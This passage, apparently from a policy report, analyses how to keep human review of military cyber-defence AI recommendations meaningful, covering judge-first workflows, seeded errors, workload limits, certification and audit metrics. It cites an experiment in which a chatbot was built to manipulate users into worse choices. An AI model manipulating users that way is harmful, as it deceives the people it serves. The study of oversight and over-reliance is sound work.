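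The answer changes if she has information that the AI lacked. Say she calls the supplier, and her judgement after the call is right 99% of the time. She and the AI now disagree about 5.9% of the machines, and she is right in 84% of those cases. She should base any decision to override the AI on information like this rather than on a general feeling of doubt.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings repeats earlier advice that full automation is often best for tasks that need no flexibility and have a low probability of system failure. Isolating a known kind of infected office computer comes close to fitting that description, but proposal (c) doesn't, because a force has too few resolved cases about foreign servers to give a reviewer a track record to defer to.

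## Reducing over-trust through procedure, workload and training

Commanders can try to reduce over-trust by changing what a reviewer sees first, what she has to write down, who else looks at the case and how many recommendations she receives. All of these changes take up reviewers' time, and some versions failed when researchers tested them. Telling a reviewer to be more careful is unlikely to prevent over-trust, because her shortcuts usually seem reasonable at the time.

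### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to reduce over-trust is to hide the AI's assessment until the reviewer has recorded her own. In the logistics-network case, she would open the connection records of two of the 40 computers and note "intrusion", "harmless" or "can't tell" with a rough likelihood before seeing that the AI has flagged a suspected command server. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this a human-first workflow, as opposed to an AI-first workflow, in which people read the recommendation and then decide whether to accept it.

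Alerts make this harder, because a reviewer who receives one already knows that the AI found something suspicious. Engineers could mix a few unflagged computers into her queue so that she can't infer the AI's verdict from seeing a computer there.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported an early and much-cited experiment on making people think before they accept advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The other versions used *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick acceptance. In one, people decided first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for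 the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is a modest effect, about a third of the typical spread in scores (*d* = 0.36). The rise in correct answers from 8% to 27% on questions where the AI was wrong is larger (*d* = 0.66). But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, and forcing didn't improve accuracy overall. Those questions were a quarter of the total, so a 19-point gain on them should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by one. This suggests that people also relied on the AI slightly less when it was right, although the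 calculation is rough because the percentages are adjusted averages. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions, but the published ratings show a milder reaction. People found the forcing versions significantly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a unit that chooses a display by its reviewers' preferences may choose a bad one. People who already enjoyed hard thinking gained the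 most from forcing, so it may be less effective for reviewers who don't, the group for whom a commander most needs it to work.

Later studies raise doubts about having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's findings available either from the start or only after a provisional decision. Those who decided first rated the advice less useful. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who decided first relied on wrong advice about as much as people who saw the advice immediately. The AI in that study then explained why its answer was better than theirs, and the researchers suspect that this rebuttal cancelled the benefit of deciding first. Time pressure may also cancel it. *Should Accrediting Bodies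 Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, a debate article in Psychiatric Times, cites a review in which up to 30% of physicians under time constraints dropped a correct first diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion.

Consumer research offers some support for having people assess the evidence before they see AI advice. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first, and often had no effect on people who had already read the reviews. The West Point experiment can't show whether the order matters, because every cadet judged before seeing any advice.

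Having the reviewer judge first seems worth a few minutes for proposals (b) and (c), provided that the AI then presents evidence on both sides rather than arguing against what she wrote. It will help little if she can't read the raw records, because her first judgement will then be a guess that she gives up as soon as the AI disagrees.

### Giving a reason for approval

Many approval forms have a comment box. Requiring reviewers to fill it in should slow them down and leave a record of what they relied on, but similar requirements have had disappointing results in tests.

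*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people who made choices with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into choosing a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Without any help, they followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment gives no sign that writing a response helped, though it doesn't prove that it did harm. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

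The successful warning is hard to copy in an operations centre because it relied on a second program to recognise manipulation. That program's output matched the researchers' script about 80% of the time during the study, down from 92% in earlier tests. A force with a program that could reliably detect its advisory AI's errors would have less need of reviewers.

What people are asked to write about an AI's plan may affect how often they accept its errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed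 work less often than those who answered "what if" questions (Cramér's *V* = 0.19, a fairly small effect).

The abstract presents this as a success for the assumptions exercise, but none of the three exercises significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the control group. In one statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Participants rated the combined exercise most helpful, although it did not significantly improve their performance.

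Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing functions did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues gave people incomplete explanations to make them work out the rest. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduced over-reliance less than complete explanations did. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in human decisions, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

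Requiring reviewers to give a reason also fails because people learn which words the form accepts. The reviewer on the supply network wrote "logs checked", which was true. A more useful form would have a field for one fact that didn't come from the AI, such as "Rang the supplier at 02:05; the address is not theirs". If she has no such fact, she should be able to enter "none", so the commander knows the approval adds little to the AI's own finding. Refusing should require no more writing than approving.

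### A second reviewer

A second reviewer, like the second approver for the ally's link, needs different information from what her colleague has, such as the ally's gateway records. The software should also hide her colleague's verdict until she has entered her own.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation with or without a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more good advice, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes reduced their over-reliance without rejecting more good advice.

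A rule that both reviewers must approve has a similar effect. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations and their mistakes are independent, the pair will block almost 10% of them. For the foreign server, this mostly causes delay. But a second reviewer is a poor remedy for proposal (a), because wrongly blocking action on an infected office computer leaves the intruder on the network for longer.

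Asking for a second opinion only when in doubt saves time, but a reviewer who trusts the AI too much will see no reason to ask. A force could require a second review for grave actions, leave it optional for the rest, and also send a few randomly chosen routine approvals to a colleague. When the two reviewers disagree, the commander should see both judgements and the evidence behind them, because the second review has no effect if the senior reviewer simply overrules the junior one.

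### A person assigned to argue against the recommendation

An assigned critic has to make the best case that the recommendation is wrong, whereas a second reviewer gives an honest opinion either way. For the 40 computers, the critic would argue that they were fetching updates, point out that six had contacted the address a month earlier, and ask who had phoned the supplier.

The assignment makes disagreement less awkward, because a sergeant who questions a system the general favours has been told to do so. It takes perhaps half an hour of a capable person's time per case, so it suits proposal (c) and a complete cut of the ally's link but hardly anything else.

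The critic has to offer a plausible alternative. In the contrastive-explanations experiment, showing people another option alongside the AI's suggestion didn't encourage them to think again, although it should have. The researchers believe this was because the other option was even worse whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong. A critic who argues only that the commander should do nothing while an intruder copies files could make a bad recommendation look good by comparison.

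Colleagues may also stop listening to someone whose job is to object. Rotating the role should help, as should requiring each objection to propose a check that staff can carry out, such as a telephone call or a search of last month's records. If no objection has led to a check in three months, the role has become a formality.

### Practice with planted mistakes

A reviewer who has seen 60 correct recommendations in a row needs a reason to keep checking carefully. Instructors can give her one by inserting *seeded errors*, recommendations they know to be wrong, and telling her soon afterwards whether she caught them. Airport security does the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

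Suppose eight of the 400 recommendations in a shift are seeded and each takes 12 minutes to check properly. Checking them takes 96 minutes, or 5% of four reviewers' time. On a live network, the execution service must also block seeded recommendations, however many people approve them. Using recorded traffic avoids the danger of carrying one out, but makes it obvious to reviewers that they are in an exercise.

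Too many planted mistakes could teach reviewers to distrust a good tool. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people take advice, notes that people who have seen an AI err may prefer a human adviser even when the AI is usually better. Feedback should therefore include correct recommendations that reviewers rejected. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. If instructors always change an address to one that obviously belongs to a software company, reviewers will learn to spot that pattern and still miss a real update server.

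### Regular work without the tool

To put Jones-Heath's demand that operators keep their skills into practice, units need to schedule time for manual work. A unit might, for example, have each analyst spend one shift in 20 sorting traffic by hand. The AI would keep running where the analyst couldn't see it, and a colleague would handle anything urgent it found. At the end of the shift, the two would compare the analyst's results with the AI's. This gives the analyst practice and can uncover intrusions that the AI missed.

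Each analyst spends one shift in 20 away from the normal queue, and work by hand is slow. The Polish doctors' declining detection rates are a reason to accept the lost time, although they don't show how much practice would have prevented the decline. One shift in 20 is a starting guess, and the unit should adjust it if analysts' unaided results get worse.

This practice is much less useful with old exercise data. An analyst who sorts the same recorded week every quarter will remember the answers and learn nothing about how the supply network behaves now. Commanders are also likely to cancel the manual shift whenever the unit is busy, so a unit with too few reviewers will probably hold few of these shifts.

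### Protecting people who refuse

These measures don't help if refusing advice damages a reviewer's career. In the invented scenario, the reviewer would have had to wake a major and explain a hunch. A rule could let her hold any recommendation for 15 minutes without permission while the duty staff make one outside check. If a superior then overruled her, the rule would require the superior to sign the approval and forbid her annual assessment from counting a reasoned refusal against her, even if the AI turned out to have been right.

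The protection should cover only refusals with a stated reason, since a reviewer could otherwise avoid both work and blame by refusing everything. Delaying the isolation of an office computer by 15 minutes can let an intruder spread, so the hold shouldn't apply to actions that the commander has pre-authorised. For those actions, the reviewer can ask for a change to the order that authorised them.

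Informal incentives, such as ranking reviewers by the number of alerts they clear, can undermine the written rule. A commander can check for this by comparing the postings and assessments of people who often refuse with those of people who rarely do.

### Whether there is time to check

Reviewers stop following checking procedures when they receive too many recommendations. In an illustrative eight-hour shift, four reviewers receive 400 recommendations. They have 4 × 480 = 1,920 minutes between them, or 4.8 minutes per recommendation. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check only 160 recommendations (40%). They must either leave the other 240 unchecked or check all 400 too briefly.

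| Arrangement | Recommendations checked properly | Time for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers, 400 recommendations | 160 | None |
| Ten reviewers, 400 recommendations | 400 | None left over |
| Four reviewers, 160 recommendations | 160 | None left over |
| Four reviewers, proper checks for 40 grave actions only | 40 | 4 minutes |
| The same, with two reviewers for each grave action | 40, twice | 2.7 minutes |

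Ten reviewers can check all 400 recommendations only if they work without a break. If meals, shift handovers, phone calls and the like take a quarter of their time, they can check 300, and checking all 400 would take 14 people. Few commands could find that many, as the Pentagon's cyber workforce of about 240,000 is 24,000 people short, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

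Reducing the number of recommendations costs less. Engineers can group alerts that rest on the same inference, so that those for the 40 computers appear as one case, and pre-authorisation can remove minor, reversible actions from the queue. Raising the threshold at which the AI reports anything also shortens the queue, but intrusions below the new threshold then go unreported.

Faster checks also help. If links to the right log entries cut a check from 12 minutes to eight, the original four reviewers could complete 240 checks instead of 160. Easier checking may also reduce over-trust directly, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

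Reserving proper checks for grave actions is probably the most realistic choice, as long as actions are sorted by what they would do and not by how confident the AI is. The remaining 360 recommendations then get a quick look, which staff shouldn't call a review. Someone also has to watch for surges that don't show up in the average. With 90 alerts waiting at 01:55, four reviewers would need four and a half hours to check them properly. When the queue exceeds what the shift can handle, the system should mark the excess "unchecked" and pass it to the commander, so that nobody mistakes a hurried approval for an independent check.

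### Qualifying people and certifying units

In a 2025 report on AI for military decisions, CSET recommended that commanders decide when and where staff may use a decision-support system, train and qualify its operators, certify units repeatedly, appoint a responsible-AI officer, and record incidents and harms.

*Operator qualification* means thorough training on what the system can and can't do. CSET wants people involved in lethal operations to pass an examination suited to their role. A reviewer who handles only the supply network might fall outside that group, although her mistakes could leave a unit without fuel. A force could base the requirement on how serious the action is, so that anyone reviewing proposal (b) or (c) must first have rejected plausible but wrong advice in a test.

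*Continuous certification* applies to the whole unit, whose staff, procedures and software all change. CSET also wants units to share performance figures with data scientists and testers. An annual certificate could be out of date within weeks if the supplier replaces the model, so a major update should require recertification. Recertification takes people away from a queue that is already too long, and the certificate is of little use if it covers only attendance and paperwork.

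The *responsible-AI officer* would work inside the unit, like a safety officer, passing on new information, raising general knowledge of AI and reporting mishaps to a higher authority. Britain already has officials with a similar title, who produced the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The officer needs a way to report past the unit's commander, who may be setting a pace too fast for people to check the AI's advice.

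The same officer would keep the *incident records*, covering faults in the system and mistakes by its users. These should include near misses, such as a wrong isolation that a reviewer caught at the last minute. The records should also give the total number of recommendations in the period, because ten mistakes in 100 recommendations and ten in 10,000 require different responses. People will stop reporting if superiors use the records to punish reviewers, so this measure depends on the protection for those who refuse a recommendation or admit an error.

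The Pentagon's newest plans concentrate on training. On 17 November 2026, Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of its chief information officer, said that AI would become a fundamental training requirement for all 79 cybersecurity roles the department now defines. He also wants to hire people based on demonstrated skill. Candidates would work through the tasks of a specific job on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice and testing, under a strict time limit, with help from AI.

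Gorak didn't mention over-trust in the remarks Vincent reported. A timed test with AI help could even reward over-trust, since a candidate who accepts every answer will finish first. Test designers could fix this with little effort by planting a few wrong answers in the AI's output and scoring how candidates handle them.

### Whether training works by itself

Evidence on whether a course alone makes people less likely to accept wrong advice is mixed and comes mostly from medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies, neither of which involved advice from an AI. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in written cases in a randomised trial by Jenkins, but training in cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors in a study by Sherbino.

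*AI Watchdog* tested whether preparing people for an AI's influence helps them resist it. People who received a briefing on manipulation beforehand followed the chatbot's steering 60.0% of the time, and those who also did a drafting exercise followed it 59.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without help. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it doesn't prove that briefings work.

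More encouraging results often don't show that training reduces over-trust. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at a higher level of training were far less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but that reflects seniority, which a two-day course can't provide. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it. But they could benefit by accepting more good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* cites a training method that reduced people's biases and led them to take more advice, which would be dangerous if the adviser were bad, though welcome if it were good.

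It is therefore too early to treat the Pentagon's training requirement as a safeguard against over-trust. Training probably helps most when it teaches a reviewer to do something specific that the AI can't do for her, such as reading connection records unaided or getting an answer from a supplier at two in the morning, though she will still need the 12 minutes to do it.

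## Testing whether the human decision is real

A unit can adopt all of these procedures while its reviewers still approve almost everything the AI proposes. An inspector judging the unit's claim that people decide therefore needs to know what the reviewers changed and whether they changed the right things.

CNN reported in September 2026 that, during the war with Iran, an analyst linked to US special operations had asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's answer wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when a closer check exposed the mistake, according to Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026). Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) treats the case as evidence that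 human judgement is indispensable, while Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks it illustrates the limits of having a human in the loop. People caught this error, but nobody has published how many others passed through the same channels, so the case can't show how often people catch them.

### What to count

An inspector can calculate most of what matters from a few measures:

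- the *refusal rate* is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject;
- the *catch rate*, as before, is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject;
- the *wrongful refusal rate* is the share of right recommendations that they reject;
- *review time* runs from the moment the evidence appears to the moment the reviewer decides;
- *accuracy* is the share of cases that end correctly, which the inspector needs for the AI alone, for people alone and for both together.

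A hypothetical unit handles 1,000 AI recommendations, each either to isolate an office computer or to leave it connected. Because there are only two options, refusing a wrong recommendation gives the right result.

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| AI is wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate is 3%, the catch rate is 25% (20 of 80) and the wrongful refusal rate is about 1% (10 of 920). The AI alone would have been right in 920 cases, and review raises that to 930, so accuracy rises only from 92% to 93%. If each review took 12 minutes, the unit spent 200 hours on a net gain of ten cases. That might be worth the time for strikes on foreign servers, but hardly for office computers.

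The inspector shouldn't accept the 3% refusal rate as proof that the AI is good and the reviewers are alert, even if the unit's commander presents it that way. Three imaginary units with the same rate show why.

| Unit | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Refusal rate | Catch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit above | 80 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 25% | 93% |
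| Reviewers who refuse at random | 80 | 2 | 28 | 3% | 2.5% | 89.4% |
| A better AI and excellent reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% | 100% |

The rate at which reviewers refuse AI recommendations doesn't show whether they are really making the decisions. If headquarters required units to refuse at least 10% of recommendations, reviewers would meet the quota whether or not the advice was bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. Acceptance rates describe what people do with advice, but judging whether they should have accepted it requires looking at good and bad advice separately.

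Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals made without reading the evidence. A reviewer who approves five pages of logs in 20 seconds hasn't read them, but one who takes ten minutes may have read them or may have been doing something else. The inspector should also ask for the spread of times, because a unit that averages five minutes may approve half its cases in ten seconds and spend nearly ten minutes on each of the rest.

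### Why reviewers approved the wrong ones

A catch rate of 25% does not explain why the reviewers approved the other 60 wrong recommendations. They may have had the right answer and dropped it, or never had it. To find out, testers can ask reviewers for their judgement both before and after they see the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues built a framework on this idea in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people rely on AI when they should, and found the framework in ten of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out its two rates as formulas, which in words are:

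relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

The illustrative 1,000 cases might break down like this.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 820 | 820 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 90 |
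| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |

The reviewers alone were right 870 times, or 87%, against 92% for the AI alone and 93% for the two together. Relative AI reliance is 90%, which is good, but relative self-reliance is only 40%, because reviewers abandoned 30 of the 50 right answers that the AI contradicted. Those 30 cases are half of the 60 wrong approvals, and protecting people who refuse to approve may help with them. In the other half, the reviewers made the same mistake as the AI, so they need better evidence, such as a call to the supplier.

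Self-reliance alone can make a unit look better than it is. It leaves out the 30 cases in which the reviewer and the AI were both wrong from the start, so a unit that shared all of the AI's blind spots could abandon no correct answers and still miss most errors. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and also found in ten studies, counts those 30 as over-reliance. Two more studies used a "dominance" view from Cabitza and colleagues, which uses every combination of first answer, advice and final answer to assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Researchers haven't agreed on one standard, so the inspector should ask for the full table and calculate the rates from it.

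Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their typical scores are a poor benchmark for a cyber unit. In most of the studies, people also answered before they saw the advice, as the West Point cadets did, which may overstate how well reviewers do when they see the AI's conclusion first. Testers can have half the reviewers answer before seeing the AI's conclusion and half after, then compare the two groups' final catch rates.

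Surveys of trust cannot replace these tests. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system that simply agrees with them, so high trust does not show whether they follow the system only when it is right.

### Ability to spot errors and willingness to refuse

A unit can raise its catch rate by refusing more advice, both right and wrong. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes this from a real improvement. It describes a reviewer by her *sensitivity* (*d′*), or how well she can tell right advice from wrong, and her *criterion* (*c*), or how readily she accepts advice whatever its quality.

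Both come from two shares in the example. Reviewers approved 98.9% of the right recommendations and 75% of the wrong ones. If *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(0.989) − *z*(0.75) ≈ 2.3 − 0.7 = 1.6

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.989) + *z*(0.75)] ≈ −1.5

A *d′* of zero would mean that reviewers couldn't tell good advice from bad, so 1.6 is respectable. The criterion of −1.5 is more striking because it is strongly negative. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in this way, uses negative values for people who tend to accept advice. These reviewers often have some sense that a recommendation is wrong but approve it anyway.

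The same reviewers, with no more skill, would get quite different results if they were readier to refuse.

| How readily they refuse | Wrong ones refused (of 80) | Right ones refused (of 920) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 20 | 10 | 93.0% |
| More readily | 40 | 48 | 91.2% |
| No leaning either way (*c* = 0) | 63 | 192 | 79.1% |

Doubling the catch rate from 25% to 50% would make the unit slightly less accurate, which isn't worth it for office computers but probably is for the foreign server. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral criterion is best when people and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting the AI's advice more readily improves accuracy when the AI is better, as it is here. But accuracy counts every error equally, and a commander should weigh some errors more heavily than others. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' impressions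 follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true in practice.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two displays can lead to equally accurate decisions but affect people's threshold for accepting evidence differently. It found that displays built around hypotheses, rather than a recommendation, left that threshold about where it was without AI. An inspector who compares only accuracy would miss this difference.

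Others have tried to turn such measurements into a figure for responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person and an automated module that both classify possible targets, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour. Such a figure could help the inspector see that a reviewer had little influence on the outcome, but it can't be used to decide who should be held accountable for the result.

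### How much 60 seeded errors can establish

In service nobody knows which 80 recommendations are wrong, so testers insert errors of their own. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 60 seeded errors. The estimate is again 25%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.11

The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 14% to 36%. That is enough to reject a commander's claim that reviewers catch most mistakes, but too wide to show whether the catch rate is above or below 27%, the point at which review of the server strike broke even in the earlier cost comparison. With 240 seeded errors, the interval would still run from about 19% to 31%, and telling 25% from 27% would take around 1,800.

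The margin of error also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If four reviewers handled 15 errors each, all 15 catches could have come from one excellent reviewer while the other three caught nothing. The inspector should ask for results by type of error and by person, though not to punish anyone.

Human review of serious actions is harder to test because realistic cases are scarce. If a test includes ten bad proposals to disable a foreign server, reviewers who catch only 74% of such proposals on average would still reject all ten about one time in 20. The force can combine cases from several exercises, as long as the software and the procedure stay the same.

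### Before fielding, in exercises and in service

Before a unit starts using the AI, testers need cases from recorded traffic for which technicians already know the answers. The traffic should come from the network where the unit will work, since CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The AI judges the cases alone, some reviewers judge them alone, and others judge them with the AI. Testers assign the cases at random and never show a reviewer the same case twice. They write down a pass mark for each type of action before seeing any results, because a mark chosen afterwards tends to be one the unit has already reached.

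At this stage testers can also check directly whether the evidence influences the decision. They take 40 correct recommendations and show half of the reviewers the genuine logs and the other half logs altered to plainly contradict the advice. If reviewers approve 95% of the recommendations with the genuine logs and 93% with the altered ones, the logs hardly affect their decisions, and the unit could get about the same approvals by showing reviewers only the AI's first line.

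Exercises then add the conditions under which people stop checking. Four reviewers face 400 recommendations on a night shift. The organisers feed in false log-ins that implicate the ally's link, silence one sensor, and have a senior officer ring to ask why the link is still open. They also hide an intruder on a computer that the AI hasn't flagged, and score the search for that intruder separately from the catch rate.

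The inspector should keep results from different hours separate. Suppose the unit catches 12 of 30 seeded errors in quiet hours and 3 of 30 during a surge. The total is still 15 of 60, but the catch rate drops from 40% to 10% when it matters most, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. People may also look harder in an exercise because they expect tricks, so the inspector should treat an exercise score as closer to the unit's best performance than to its usual one.

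Once the system is in service, testers can keep inserting a few errors, with the safeguards that stop anyone from acting on them. They should also audit real decisions, which lets them estimate the catch rate without inserted errors. Staff who can't see the original verdict might re-examine a random 100 of the unit's 970 approvals and all 30 refusals. If six of the 100 approvals were wrong, about 58 of the 970 probably were. If 20 of the refusals were justified, the unit caught 20 of about 78 errors, or about 26%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. The audit works only where someone eventually learns whether the AI's advice was right, so it suits office computers better than foreign servers.

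A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A supplier's update can change a model's errors even if it improves the model overall, a problem Wei and Shu call *version drift*. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy adds to the problem by requiring the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. The article argues that testing once and then deploying indefinitely no longer works for models that change constantly.

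A short test could fit in 30 days, though the schedule would be tight. At eight seeded errors a shift, a unit needs about eight shifts to reach 60 errors. Reaching 240 would take 30 shifts, which at one shift a day would fill the whole month and leave no time to fix any problems.

### What a decision record must hold

Tests show how reviewers usually behave, but if a particular decision goes wrong, investigators have to reconstruct what one person knew at the time. For the hypothetical night when staff isolated 40 computers that were only fetching updates, a useful record might look like this.

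| Question | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| What did the screen show? | Saved image of the first page, headed "Command server identified"; model version 4.2 |
| For how long? | 02:01:10 to 02:03:20 |
| What else did the reviewer consult? | Connection record of one computer, open for 25 seconds; no calls |
| What was available but unopened? | Second page, with the six older contacts; list of approved software |
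| Who approved, and on what authority? | Night reviewer, then the duty commander under the standing order |
| Why? | "Logs checked"; facts from outside the AI: none |
| What did the approver assume others had checked? | That someone had asked the supplier |
| What were the conditions? | 90 other alerts waiting |
| What happened afterwards? | Technicians identified the supplier's server at 09:40 |

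Investigators who have only the approval and the note "logs checked" would probably blame the reviewer. With the full record, they can also see the queue, the heading that stated a guess as a fact, and the call that everyone thought someone else had made.

Wei and Shu also want the log to include the prompts and every human intervention. The prompts matter because a reviewer's own question can steer a language model's answer. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient and want mandatory human checkpoints, along with decision logs that others can audit. The log lets an inspector see whether anything happened at the checkpoint. The unit must also keep records of refusals and expired proposals, because nobody can calculate a catch rate from approvals alone.

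Analysts also have to label an AI's finding as AI-generated when they pass it on. In the Chinese ship case, the analyst used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which then went through the normal channels. Chip.pl calls this a kind of laundering of authority, because the next reader sees an official document that an analyst has apparently vetted rather than a chatbot's answer. Including the line "cargo identified by a language model; no person has checked the manifest" might have prompted the check much earlier.

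The row about assumptions has a precedent outside cyber operations. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators found faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. Officials said some staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps to select and prioritise targets, to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If each approver had been required to record who had checked the age of the imagery, the record would have exposed the gap in checking, provided someone had time to read it.

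Timing reviewers changes how they behave. If superiors punish short reviews, reviewers will leave the screen open while they do something else. The times are more reliable if the unit uses them to find overloaded shifts rather than lazy individuals.

### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

Much of this record will be classified, often for good reason, because it could reveal which sensors the force has, what the force knows about an adversary and which tricks its reviewers miss. Even the catch rate is sensitive. An adversary who learns that reviewers catch only a quarter of false recommendations knows that planting false data is worth the effort.

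Outsiders depend on leaks when the military doesn't publish its full findings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the Pentagon hasn't released its full investigation and that some details rest on accounts from officials. By those accounts, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Outsiders can't check whether this was the main cause of the strike or only the one officials chose to mention.

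A force can still allow independent review. The inspector should have the necessary clearance, work outside the unit's chain of command, choose the seeded errors and withhold the answers until the test is over. The force can keep the cases and rates secret while publishing who ran the test, when, on how many cases, for which types of action, and whether the unit met a standard set in advance. For proposal (b), it could show the ally the actual results, because the ally would lose its shipment data after a wrong approval. The public would learn much less than it would from a full report, and a legislature would need closed hearings to learn the rest.

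### What armed forces have published

No armed force appears to have published a catch rate for reviewers in a cyber unit. The public results from 2025 and 2026 measure other things.

The closest official tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which software proposes courses of action to battle managers. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in the second sprint, in summer 2025, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and about as accurately as people. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, although the department says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some options weren't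 viable, for example because the software matched an infrared weapon to a target without allowing for cloud.

The third sprint, later that year, gave a comparison more favorable to the software. People took around 19 minutes and 48% of their options were viable, while the best software took less than a minute and reached 97%, Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. These figures compare the best software with typical people. The people were also deliberately put under stress, and some were working outside their own field, according to Diena.lt's *Ar dirbtinis intelektas gali pakeisti generolus?*, which relays earlier coverage.

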